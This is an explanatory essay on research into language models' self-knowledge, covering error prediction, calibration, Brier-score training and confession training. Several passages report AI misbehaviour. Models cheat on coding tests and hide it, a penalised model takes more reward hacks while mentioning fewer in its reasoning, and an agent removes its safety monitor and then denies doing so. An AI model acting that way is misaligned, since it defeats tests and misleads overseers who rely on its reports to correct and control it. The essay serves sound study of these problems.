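Suppose another adviser reads Adviser B's questions and answers and flags the same 25 answers that B does. B's flags are still useful, but the user could get the same information from the other adviser. Similarly, if a second AI model can predict a chatbot's errors as well as the chatbot can, developers could use the second model for the warnings, and the chatbot wouldn't need to assess itself.

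The chatbot's own report would add information if the chatbot had privileged access, a way of knowing its own states that an outside observer with the same public evidence lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hunger. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, but other people have to go by your expression or what you tell them.

Researchers test for privileged access by having a model and an outsider predict the same thing about the model. Both see the same questions and, in many versions, the same record of the model's past answers. If the model predicts better, it may have information the outsider lacks. If they do equally well, the model may be relying on cues the outsider can also see, such as how obscure a question's topic is.

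The answer depends on what the models are predicting about themselves. In the earlier example, a model gives 1931 as the opening date of a bridge that opened in 1934. The model might correctly predict that it will give this date, which is knowledge of its behaviour. It might also correctly report that 1931 comes to it more strongly than any other date, which is knowledge of an internal state. But it could do both without knowing that the date is wrong. Researchers call all three kinds of knowledge "introspection", so evidence for one can be mistaken for evidence for another.

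### Signals of error inside a model

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for knowledge of errors in the internal activity of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They recorded each model's activity as it finished reading a question, before it answered, and trained probes to predict from this activity whether a particular model would get the question right. One probe used that model's own activity. Others used a different model's activity on the same question to predict whether the original model would be right.

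A model's own activity gave no reliable advantage on the full sets of questions. The published figures from a follow-up that added a larger Qwen model imply that this activity predicted the model's success on factual questions with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. The best outside probe was always within about 0.02 of that.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this comparison was misleading. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. An outsider that could perfectly predict its own correctness, but had no information about the other model, would therefore predict the other model's correctness about 80% of the time by assuming the two were the same.

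The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own activity predicted its success better than the outsider's did, for all three models on all three factual datasets. A model's own activity gave no advantage on mathematics, and on one set of school arithmetic problems the outsiders mostly did better. This makes sense if models have memorized different facts but the same calculations are hard for all of them. The advantage on factual questions was absent in a model's early layers and grew in later ones, as we would expect if it came from retrieving memorized facts.

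However, the advantage was small, averaging between 0.015 and 0.034 for the three original models in the follow-up. Predictions from the models' own activity were close to chance on these questions, with an AUROC of about 0.50 to 0.57. Selecting these questions also puts the outsider at a disadvantage, because any signal of when the outsider itself is right now misleads its predictions about the model. The result suggests that models have some private information about their factual errors, but not enough to help much on ordinary questions.

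### Whether models can report it

A user can't read a model's internal activity, so they have to go by what the model says. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Before trying each question, the model had to say yes or no when asked whether it could answer it.

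Moran and Whiting use "individuated metacognition" to mean a model's ability to judge its chances of answering a particular question correctly, in a way specific to that model and without first working out the answer. A model doesn't show this ability if it predicts that it will fail a question because such questions are hard for all models.

Moran and Whiting's main test compares models in pairs. Suppose Claude predicts that it can answer a question and Gemini predicts that it can't. If both predict their own abilities accurately, Claude should do better than Gemini on questions like this, and Gemini should do better when the predictions are reversed. Moran and Whiting measured this with a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. It averaged 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics.

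Even these small correlations vanished among models of similar accuracy. A strong model that usually says yes tends to outperform a weak model that usually says no, even if neither knows anything about the particular question.

One set of mathematics problems was an apparent exception, with a correlation of 0.072 that persisted among models of similar accuracy. Almost all of that correlation came from pairs in which only one model had special training in reasoning. The reasoning models often solved the problem while deciding whether they could, then reported the outcome. Between two reasoning models, the correlation wasn't significant.

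Moran and Whiting exclude these cases because the models are calculating instead of drawing on self-knowledge. Users may not care about this distinction, since someone who tries a problem and gets stuck has an excellent reason to say they can't do it. But trying the problem first takes about as much work as answering it, so it is little use to an agent deciding whether the problem is worth attempting. Another model could also read the attempt and draw the same conclusion.

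Moran and Whiting also compared three ways of predicting whether a model would be right. They asked the model 20 times whether it could answer the question and counted how often it said yes. They averaged one yes-or-no answer from each model. They also trained a simple classifier on the question and the model's reasoning about whether it could answer, using features such as length and the number of words like "maybe" and "stuck". The table gives the AUROC for each.

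| Subject and model | Model's own report | Consensus of all models | Classifier reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Mixed subjects, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Scientific programming, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Olympiad mathematics, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| General knowledge, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
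| General knowledge, GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The consensus beat the model's own report in six of the seven cases and tied in the other. The report could still add something, because a weaker predictor can catch errors that a stronger one misses. The comparison of pairs is better evidence on that point because it sets aside what the models have in common, and very little remained after that.

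The classifier did best on law and mixed subjects, so a model's reasoning can contain clues that are missing from its final yes-or-no answer. But an outsider can also read that reasoning once the model has written it down.

Ashuach and colleagues count information inside a model as privileged knowledge even if the model can't express it, while Moran and Whiting consider only what the model says. Both studies could be right, because a model might have a weak internal signal that it is about to misremember a date without that signal affecting its yes-or-no answer. Neither study traced such a signal from a model's internal activity to its words.

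Models can also look for errors after answering. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model checked both its own wrong answers and wrong answers from elsewhere. How well it spotted the errors depended on how plausible the answers were, not just on whether it had written them. This looks like a general ability to judge answers, which another model could have too.

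### Predicting one's own behaviour

The best-known evidence for privileged access is about behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own responses, such as what the second character would be or whether they would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

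On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time, despite being the more capable model. Giving GPT-4o more examples barely helped. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it (49.4% vs. 36.6%), so the result doesn't just reflect which model was better at the task.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on responses from a different model, without giving it new examples of predictions. Where its behaviour changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. An outsider with only records of the old behaviour would have had no reason to change its predictions.

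The researchers suggest that a model does this by silently working out its response and then reading off the second character. That would explain why models failed to predict features of long responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer under pressure from a user. It was correct 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

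Binder and colleagues point out that a model can silently work out its answer and compute the second character. This doesn't reveal whether the answer is correct, because that depends on facts the model has no direct access to. They also mention a 2022 study in which Kadavath and colleagues compared models' predictions of their own errors with outsiders' predictions of those errors. The results were mixed but generally positive, in models about as capable as GPT-3.

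A model might also predict itself well because no other model is so similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this by including nearly identical models, such as ones that differed only in the random numbers at the start of their training. They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences with its answer when asked which was better English.

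If a model had privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. One model's answers matched another's probabilities better the more alike the two were, but being the same model gave no extra advantage. The same was true when models had to choose the next word in a text. However, these models had not been trained to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models predicted themselves poorly before such training.

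More recent studies disagree with each other. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that even without such training, models estimated the spread of their own responses better than other models did. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its answer helped others predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models learned to predict how their answers would change if the prompt changed, and neither predicted its own changes better than the other model did when trained on the same data. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage, except in one pair of models.

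### Reporting internal states

A language model's temperature setting controls how random its word choices are. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan describe a Gemini model that correctly inferred whether its temperature was high or low. They count this as a modest form of introspection because the temperature helped cause the model's report.

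*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) disputes that models have special access to their own states. In its experiments, models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models reading the same text. As Aoki and colleagues describe the results, models usually said their temperature was high after writing a "crazy" sentence and low after writing a factual one, whatever the actual setting. They were judging the style of the text, which an outside reader could also do.

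*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Jack Lindsey, Anthropic, 2026) describes a test with no such text to judge. Researchers record how a model's internal activity changes when it processes a concept such as "bread". Later, they add that pattern to its activity during an unrelated conversation and ask whether it notices an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

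*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test on two large open models, Qwen and Llama, with 821 concepts. In trials with a coherent response, Qwen reported an injected thought 4% to 54% of the time and Llama 4% to 32%, depending on which layer received the pattern. Neither model reported one in the 80 trials without an injection. But they named the right concept at most 14% of the time, and three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple".

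Some of these reports were spurious. With an injection at one of the better layers, Qwen also reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened, though they usually can't identify it.

This ability may not help with ordinary errors. If a model wrongly gives 1931 as an answer because its training data repeated the mistake, nothing unusual has to happen inside it. Ashuach and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models' internal states looked the same when they retrieved false information as when they gave correct answers.

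### Reports that bypass the state they describe

A report can match a state without depending on it if it relies on something else that usually accompanies that state. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this causal bypass in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. For example, a fuel gauge that estimated the remaining fuel from the distance driven since the last fill-up would be right on most days, but a leak in the tank wouldn't change its reading.

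Tang and colleagues trained small models to report how active one of their own neurons was at a particular word. Ordinary training produced accurate reports on new text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in later layers. The models seemed to be guessing the value from the text.

The researchers fixed most of this by also overwriting values during training and teaching the models to report the new ones. The reports then followed the neuron more closely, and they also became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali, where the researchers hadn't changed anything. But the models couldn't report on neurons or layers that were not part of their training.

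A model's expressions of doubt could involve the same kind of bypass. It might learn to say "I'm not sure" about obscure bridges because it usually gets them wrong. If its developers then teach it the opening dates of a thousand obscure bridges, it may go on doubting answers that are now right. An outside monitor that judged by obscurity would make the same mistake. A report that depended on what the model remembered would change along with its memory. Tang and colleagues' method suggests checking for this by changing what the model knows and seeing whether its confidence changes too.

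Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for signs of this dependence inside a model. They trained a Qwen model to make choices for fictional characters with randomly generated preferences, such as how much Gregor Samsa cares about the noise and price of a washing machine. The model soon chose well, but its descriptions of the preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After more training on the choices alone, the correlation rose to 0.83.

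They then made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one model in each pair described its preferences accurately. The accurate models relied on more similar parts of the network for choosing and describing, with an average similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. This suggests that their descriptions came from the preferences that guided their choices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that in an earlier experiment of this kind, training may instead have given the model a stored fact about its preferences that it could recite without monitoring its decisions.

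### Training a separate observer

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a way to train a model to answer questions about itself. The researchers gave the model Qwen3.6-27B a second role, the observer, in addition to its usual role as an assistant. The observer runs on the same network as the assistant but answers in a separate channel, and its training rewards only accuracy. The researchers determined the right answers for training by sampling the assistant's behaviour.

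In one example, the assistant falsely claims to have run some code and repeats the claim when the user asks about it. The observer correctly reports that the assistant never ran the code.

The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of bad behaviour, including flattering users and cheating on programming tasks. Its average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.776 for asking the assistant. Two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen scored 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence of privileged access.

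That gap probably exaggerates the advantage. A more capable outside model that read the conversations without any of this training scored 0.828, so the two trained outsiders were weak baselines. When the observer and the outside reader both reasoned before stating a probability, they scored almost the same, at 0.823 and 0.822. Some of the tests were also small, with only 40 cases of cheating.

Training the observer also made the assistant's answers more informative when it was asked directly, raising the AUROC from 0.776 to 0.892, although the researchers don't know why.

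These questions were mostly about what the assistant had done, so the answers can be checked against its behaviour. Sampling that behaviour wouldn't establish whether the bridge opened in 1931. Developers could train an observer to predict factual errors, but they would need a set of correct answers. The researchers also say that their observer may only have learned to model the assistant's behaviour, as any good predictor would, without being able to report internal states that don't show in that behaviour.

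### Whether a report needs privileged access to be useful

Song and colleagues found no privileged access, but their models' answers were still informative about grammar. The answers were well above chance, and in models with at least 70 billion parameters they were more accurate than the models' own probabilities. Likewise, a chatbot that says "I'm not sure" about obscure bridges can save its users from mistakes, even if any other chatbot would have given the same warning.

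A model's own warning also comes with the answer, while an outside monitor has to be run separately. With the earlier losses of 10 for an uncaught error and 1 for a check, someone who relies on Adviser B's flags loses 75. If a monitor raised the same flags and running it added 0.1 per answer, the loss would rise to 85. If the monitor instead caught 18 of the 20 errors with 25 flags, the loss would fall to 55. Using B's flags as well would then help only if they caught at least one of the two remaining errors without requiring many extra checks.

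Privileged access would matter most for questions that one model gets right and others get wrong, because an outsider's sense of difficulty is misleading there. Ashuach and colleagues found their small advantage on these questions, but even a model's own activity predicted its success little better than chance. If two chatbots give different dates for the bridge, the user would do better to look up the date than to ask either chatbot how sure it is.

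## How training and incentives change what models say about themselves

When a chatbot wrongly says that a bridge opened in 1931 and gives no warning, it may be unable to detect the error because nothing inside it distinguishes this date from a correct one. Or it may have some internal sign of the error that never reaches the user. We can call the second case unwillingness to report the error, though the model needn't want anything, since its training may have favoured answers that sound certain.

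Developers need to know whether a model that describes itself inaccurately is unable or unwilling to do better, because incentives help only with unwillingness. If you pay people to name colours correctly, those who were being careless will improve, but a colour-blind person will still confuse red and green.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both problems contribute to false answers. A language model first learns from a huge collection of text, but it can't learn some facts reliably this way. A stranger's birthday can't be worked out from patterns in the text, so the model will often get it wrong if it appeared only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no mistakes.

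Kalai and colleagues explain why later training doesn't teach models to say "I don't know" by comparing them to students taking exams. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is 10% sure of an answer gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. Any chance of being right makes guessing better than leaving a blank, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know.

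Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know." In the tenth, another model grades each response on a scale of 1 to 10, and under the grading instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response containing false statements. Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better on average than "I don't know" when the search fails.

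This argument identifies the behaviour that scores best, but it doesn't prove that models guess because of the scoring. Whether they do depends on how developers train them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a similar argument about benchmarks and adds that training on human feedback rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. The connection is more direct for models that reason before answering. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the standard training method gives these models one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise, so training is scored like the exam.

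The argument also mainly concerns whether a model should answer, rather than how confident it should sound. If a grader gives "1931, but I'm not sure" the same score as "1931", hedging neither lowers nor raises the model's score, so the model has no incentive to learn when to hedge.

### What a penalty does

Kalai and colleagues propose taking points away for wrong answers and telling the model how many. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence level that the tester chooses. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is:

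p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A penalty of 1 sets the bar at 50%, a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. (The paper prints 2 as the penalty for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

The table shows how the three advisers would score on their 100 questions if each answered only when doing so was worthwhile.

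| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Adviser A | Adviser B | Adviser C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 65 | 80 |
| 3 | 75% | 20 | 55 | 60 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | 25 | 0 |

With no penalty, Adviser B's ability to spot its doubtful answers doesn't improve its score, so it ties with A. Once wrong answers lose a point, B does better by withholding the 25 answers it would have flagged, and it overtakes C when the penalty is above 4. Adviser A can't benefit from withholding doubtful answers because it is 80% sure of everything. It answers every question until the required confidence passes 80%, then answers none. A penalty can make a model use its existing ability to tell which of its answers are doubtful, but doesn't improve that ability.

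AA-Omniscience, the factual test described earlier, takes off one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Claude Fable 5.1's extra answers are right half the time, so they don't change its score.

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state how confident a model should be before it answers. Without that threshold, a model that guesses often will score better when the penalty for wrong answers is small, and one that often declines to answer will score better when the penalty is large. With it, a model can adjust to the penalty. Testers could then ask the same questions with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, and check whether the answers given at each threshold are correct at least that often. Kalai and colleagues also want these penalties in the benchmarks that developers already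 compete on, because a few separate tests for hallucination wouldn't outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

### Why the Brier score rewards honest numbers

A penalty of this kind affects only whether the model answers. To train the model to say how sure it is, developers have to score the confidence level it gives, and many obvious scoring methods reward exaggeration.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right, and its penalty is the gap between its stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If its stated confidence is 60%, the penalty is 0.4 when it is right and 0.6 when it is wrong, or 0.48 on average. If its stated confidence is 100%, the penalty is 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, or 0.40 on average, which is the lowest average penalty it can get.

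The Brier score squares the gap, which makes large gaps much more costly. Now "60%" loses 0.24 on average, "90%" loses 0.33 and "100%" loses 0.40. In general, if the chance of being right is p and the model says q, the average loss is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second part doesn't depend on q, and the first part is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true probability.

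The "true" probability p is the chance that the answer is right given the information the model has, since the bridge either opened in 1931 or it didn't. If nothing in that information distinguishes the 1931 answer from the model's correct answers, training with the Brier score won't lead the model to report 10% confidence in it.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, minus the Brier loss on its stated confidence. Under this reward, an honest answer with a chance p of being right earns p² on average, which is more than 0 whenever p is above 0. The model would earn exactly 0 by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence, so it has no reason to do that. The logarithmic score also rewards true probabilities, but if Damani and colleagues had used it, a model that was 50% sure would average about −0.19 by answering honestly. It would do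 better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would still earn 0.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They compared the trained model with the original and with one trained only on right and wrong answers, then tested all three on six other sets of questions.

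| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks | AUROC on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Trained on right and wrong | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Trained with the Brier score | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Using the Brier score barely reduced accuracy and improved both calibration and discrimination. Discrimination remained almost as good on the other tasks, but calibration did not. A separate model trained to judge the answers discriminated almost as well on the original task, with an AUROC of 0.66, but reached only 0.58 on the others.

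### Overconfidence after training

The model trained only on right and wrong answers was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37. These two figures add up to 1, and its AUROC was no better than chance, as we would expect if the model said "100%" nearly every time. Its results on the other tasks fit the same pattern. The original model was already badly overconfident, with an average confidence of roughly 93%, and training removed the little doubt it expressed.

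This training reduced calibration error on the original task because accuracy rose more than confidence did. But on the other tasks, accuracy hardly changed and calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

Training never required this model to state its confidence, so it neither penalized nor encouraged expressing doubt. Damani and colleagues found that the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answers still gave some information about its errors, with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.50 for its stated confidence. This is the clearest sign in these results that the model failed to report information it had. On the other tasks, the probabilities were less informative, with an AUROC of 0.60, so the model had less to report.

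This result comes from one small model, but it fits a wider pattern. Damani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. They also cite studies in which reasoning models were worse calibrated and hallucinated more than the models they came from, especially when the reward depended only on correctness.

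Kalai and colleagues note that later training reduces some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. After this training, a model can make fewer false statements but state the remaining ones with more confidence. The results with the Brier score suggest that the problem lies in what developers reward, since reinforcement learning can also improve calibration.

### Training models to confess

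Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to confess their own misbehaviour after answering. According to Yona and colleagues, the models learned to admit intentional violations of safety rules but not hallucinations.

Suppose a model earns a point for code that passes a set of tests, and it passes them by cheating. If it loses that point by admitting this, training will teach it not to admit it. Training can encourage confession only if an honest report earns a separate reward and doesn't reduce the reward for the task, and the model also has to know what to confess.

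A model that knowingly breaks a rule has the information it needs to report doing so. It may have written out a plan to break the rule, or the conversation may contain the forbidden action. A model that gives the wrong date for a bridge has no such record. Yona and colleagues conclude that a model can't learn to report errors it doesn't represent internally, and that hallucinations are therefore not just bad behaviour that training can correct.

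Models have a weak internal signal of many of their factual errors, so it goes too far to say that such errors in general have "no internal representation." The internal activity of the models that Ashuach and colleagues studied contained some information about which factual questions the models would get right. Damani and colleagues taught a model to put this kind of information into words.

A model may have some sign that an answer is wrong, but too weak a sign to prompt a confession. Suppose a model is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, 20 of which are wrong, and has to say whether each one is wrong. The most accurate reply is "no" every time, so it honestly confesses to none of its errors. If it could state a probability, it would give each answer a 20% chance of being wrong, and the user would know to be careful. Confessions are therefore better suited to reporting whether a model did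 something than how unsure it is.

Training may also contribute to the failure. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* points out that confession training teaches only one kind of report, and that a model can give a sincere but incorrect description of its own actions. Its experiments roughly indicate how much honesty alone can achieve. Fine-tuning the assistant for general honesty raised the AUROC of its answers about its own conduct from 0.776 to 0.864, and adding an instruction to be honest raised it further, to 0.884, still below the observer's 0.907.

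If honesty training left the assistant's self-knowledge unchanged, then most of the shortfall came from unwillingness. But that assumption is uncertain, because learning from honest examples could also make a model better at keeping track of what it has done. All these questions were also about conduct, where we expect honesty to make the most difference.

### Punishing the admission

Training can also teach a model to stop admitting things. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or "reward hack", gets a high score without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem.

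A model can avoid a penalty like this by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

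If we treat the 26% as an increase in the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it mentioned 89 and did not mention 11. By the end it took 126 and mentioned about 80, leaving about 46 unmentioned. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought its behaviour had improved, when it was taking more shortcuts and the number it left unmentioned had roughly quadrupled.

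This was a single small training run and not part of any model Google released. But in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Training could also suppress expressions of doubt. If raters prefer confident answers, a model can get higher ratings by becoming more accurate or by dropping its hedges, and dropping hedges is easier. Penalising doubt in the model's reasoning could do more harm. On law questions, Moran and Whiting's classifier predicted a model's success far better than the model's own report did, partly by counting words like "maybe" in its reasoning. A developer who trained those words away would lose the better predictor without reducing the model's mistakes.

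Disclosing doubt resembles disclosing a shortcut only up to a point. Investigators can often find traces of a shortcut in the solution even when the reasoning doesn't mention it, which is how Google could count the undisclosed ones. Doubt leaves no such trace, so a developer who wants to know whether a model is hiding it has to compare what the model says with other signals, such as how much its answers vary, and with an answer key. Disclosing a shortcut also mostly requires candour, but for disclosures of doubt to be useful, the model must also be more doubtful about its wrong answers than its right ones. If Google's model had gone on mentioning every shortcut, its developers would have known about all of them. A chatbot that mentioned all its doubts would still not flag an error like 1931 if it had no doubts about that date.

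### Honesty about conduct and accuracy about competence

*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026), which covers OpenAI's October report, describes an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The agent was moving a program to a new system and removed the monitor to match a reference version. It seems to have failed at honesty about its conduct. It had considered whether to preserve the monitoring, so the information was available to it at some point. It may have concealed the removal, or it may have described what it was supposed to do without checking what it had done. OpenAI says the behaviour could be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, but that it has no "satisfying explanation" yet.

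An agent like this could still be excellent at judging its competence. The Brier score doesn't depend on what a model says about its actions, so a model could learn to give perfectly calibrated confidence in its answers while denying that it ever removed a monitor. It is just as possible for a model to learn to confess every broken rule but remain overconfident in its answers, stating with complete confidence that the bridge opened in 1931.

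Developers can't assume that success in training a model to admit shortcuts carries over to admitting doubts, or the reverse. The failure of confession training to help with hallucinations is some evidence that it doesn't. The same training mistake can also affect both. A model that admits shortcuts or doubts only when the grader rewards admissions resembles the frightened person in Jones's example, and it may behave differently if it suspects that nobody is scoring it.

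In one situation, a model's accuracy about its competence depends on its honesty about its conduct. Suppose a model writes code that passes the tests by recognising them, then says it is 95% sure the code is right. If training counts passing the tests as being right, this number may be perfectly calibrated and earn a good Brier score. But a user who wants to run the code on real data will take it to mean that the code works. Better calibration against those tests would not correct the misunderstanding, but the model could correct it by telling the user how the code passed.

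## What behavioural evidence would justify relying on reports of doubt

Users can't see how a chatbot learned to say "I'm not sure", or what its training rewarded. But they, or someone testing on their behalf, can compare how often its answers were wrong when it said this with how often they were wrong when it didn't. This record can justify relying on the chatbot's reports of doubt, and on its answers when it reports none. How good the record has to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

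### What a flag is worth

Adviser B flagged 15 of its 20 wrong answers (75%) and 10 of its 80 right ones (12.5%), so a flag is six times as common on a wrong answer as on a right one. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for using it:

odds of error after the flag = odds of error before the flag × likelihood ratio

Before we know whether B flagged an answer, the answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, or odds of 1 to 4. A flag multiplies those odds by 6, giving 6 to 4, or a 60% chance. B leaves 25% of its wrong answers and 87.5% of its right ones unflagged, a likelihood ratio of about 0.29, so the absence of a flag lowers the odds to 1 to 14, or a chance of about 7%.

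We could have read both percentages directly from B's record. The ratio helps when we use B in a field where it is more or less accurate than in the test, provided it still flags the same shares of its right and wrong answers.

| Chance of error beforehand | After a flag | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 60% | 7% |
| 50% | 86% | 22% |

In a field where B gets half its answers wrong, an unflagged answer is slightly more likely to be wrong than an average answer in the original test. B might well be worse at flagging errors in a field it knows less about, in which case more than 22% of its unflagged answers would be wrong.

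Whether these chances justify skipping a check depends on the stakes. If an error is 10 times as bad as having to make a check, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10%. B's unflagged answers are wrong about 7% of the time, so the user can leave them unchecked. If an error is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%, and the user should check everything. To make skipping checks worthwhile in that case, B would need an error rate below 1% among its unflagged answers. With the same accuracy and the same number of false alarms, it would have to flag more than 96% of its errors instead of 75%.

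### How many answers to test

So far we have treated the rates in B's record as exact, but the record covers only 100 answers. B made 5 errors in 75 unflagged answers. If its true error rate on such answers were 13.5%, it would still make 5 or fewer errors in 75 answers about one time in twenty. At 95% confidence, the test shows only that the rate is below about 13.5%, which isn't low enough to justify skipping checks when an error costs 10.

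Someone who only wants the lowest average loss can still act on the best estimate, 7%, but a hospital that wants assurance before it stops checking needs a bigger test. With four times as many questions and the same proportions of errors and flags, the upper limit would fall to just under 10%.

At higher stakes, a tester hopes to find no errors among the unflagged answers. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n unflagged answers are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% for a rate of 1% and 300 answers. So if a tester finds no errors in 300 unflagged answers, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of answers, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the tester finds one error, the test needs about 475 answers in total to support the 1% limit.

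These figures apply only to the kind of question in the test. Three hundred questions about famous bridges provide no assurance about obscure bridges, let alone drug doses. A developer who wanted the 1% limit in each of 20 subjects would need 6,000 unflagged answers without an error. Since B flags a quarter of its answers, the test would need about 8,000 questions with known answers. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so if 50 questions depend on one faulty source that the model learned from, they are closer to one trial than to 50.

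### Calibration without knowledge

Adviser A's good calibration record cannot replace any of this counting, because A gets a perfect record by saying "80%" every time. A forecaster could also get a perfect record by giving a 50% chance of rain every morning in a place where it rains every other day.

That trick relies on a steady rate of rain. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that other methods can make a forecaster as calibrated as we like in the long run, even if an opponent who knows the method chooses the weather each day.

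One such method uses only the forecaster's own record. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days when the forecaster said "40%", and on less than 50% of the days when they said "50%". Today the forecaster picks one of these two numbers at random. Rain would improve the record for "50%" and worsen the record for "40%", and a dry day would do the opposite. With the right odds for the pick, the gains and losses cancel out on average, and the gaps between the forecasts and the actual frequency of rain shrink as the number of forecasts grows. The opponent can't prevent this without knowing how the pick will turn out. A suitable pair always exists unless some number's record is already exact. "0%" can never be too high and "100%" can never be too low, so somewhere between them the forecasts must switch from too low to too high.

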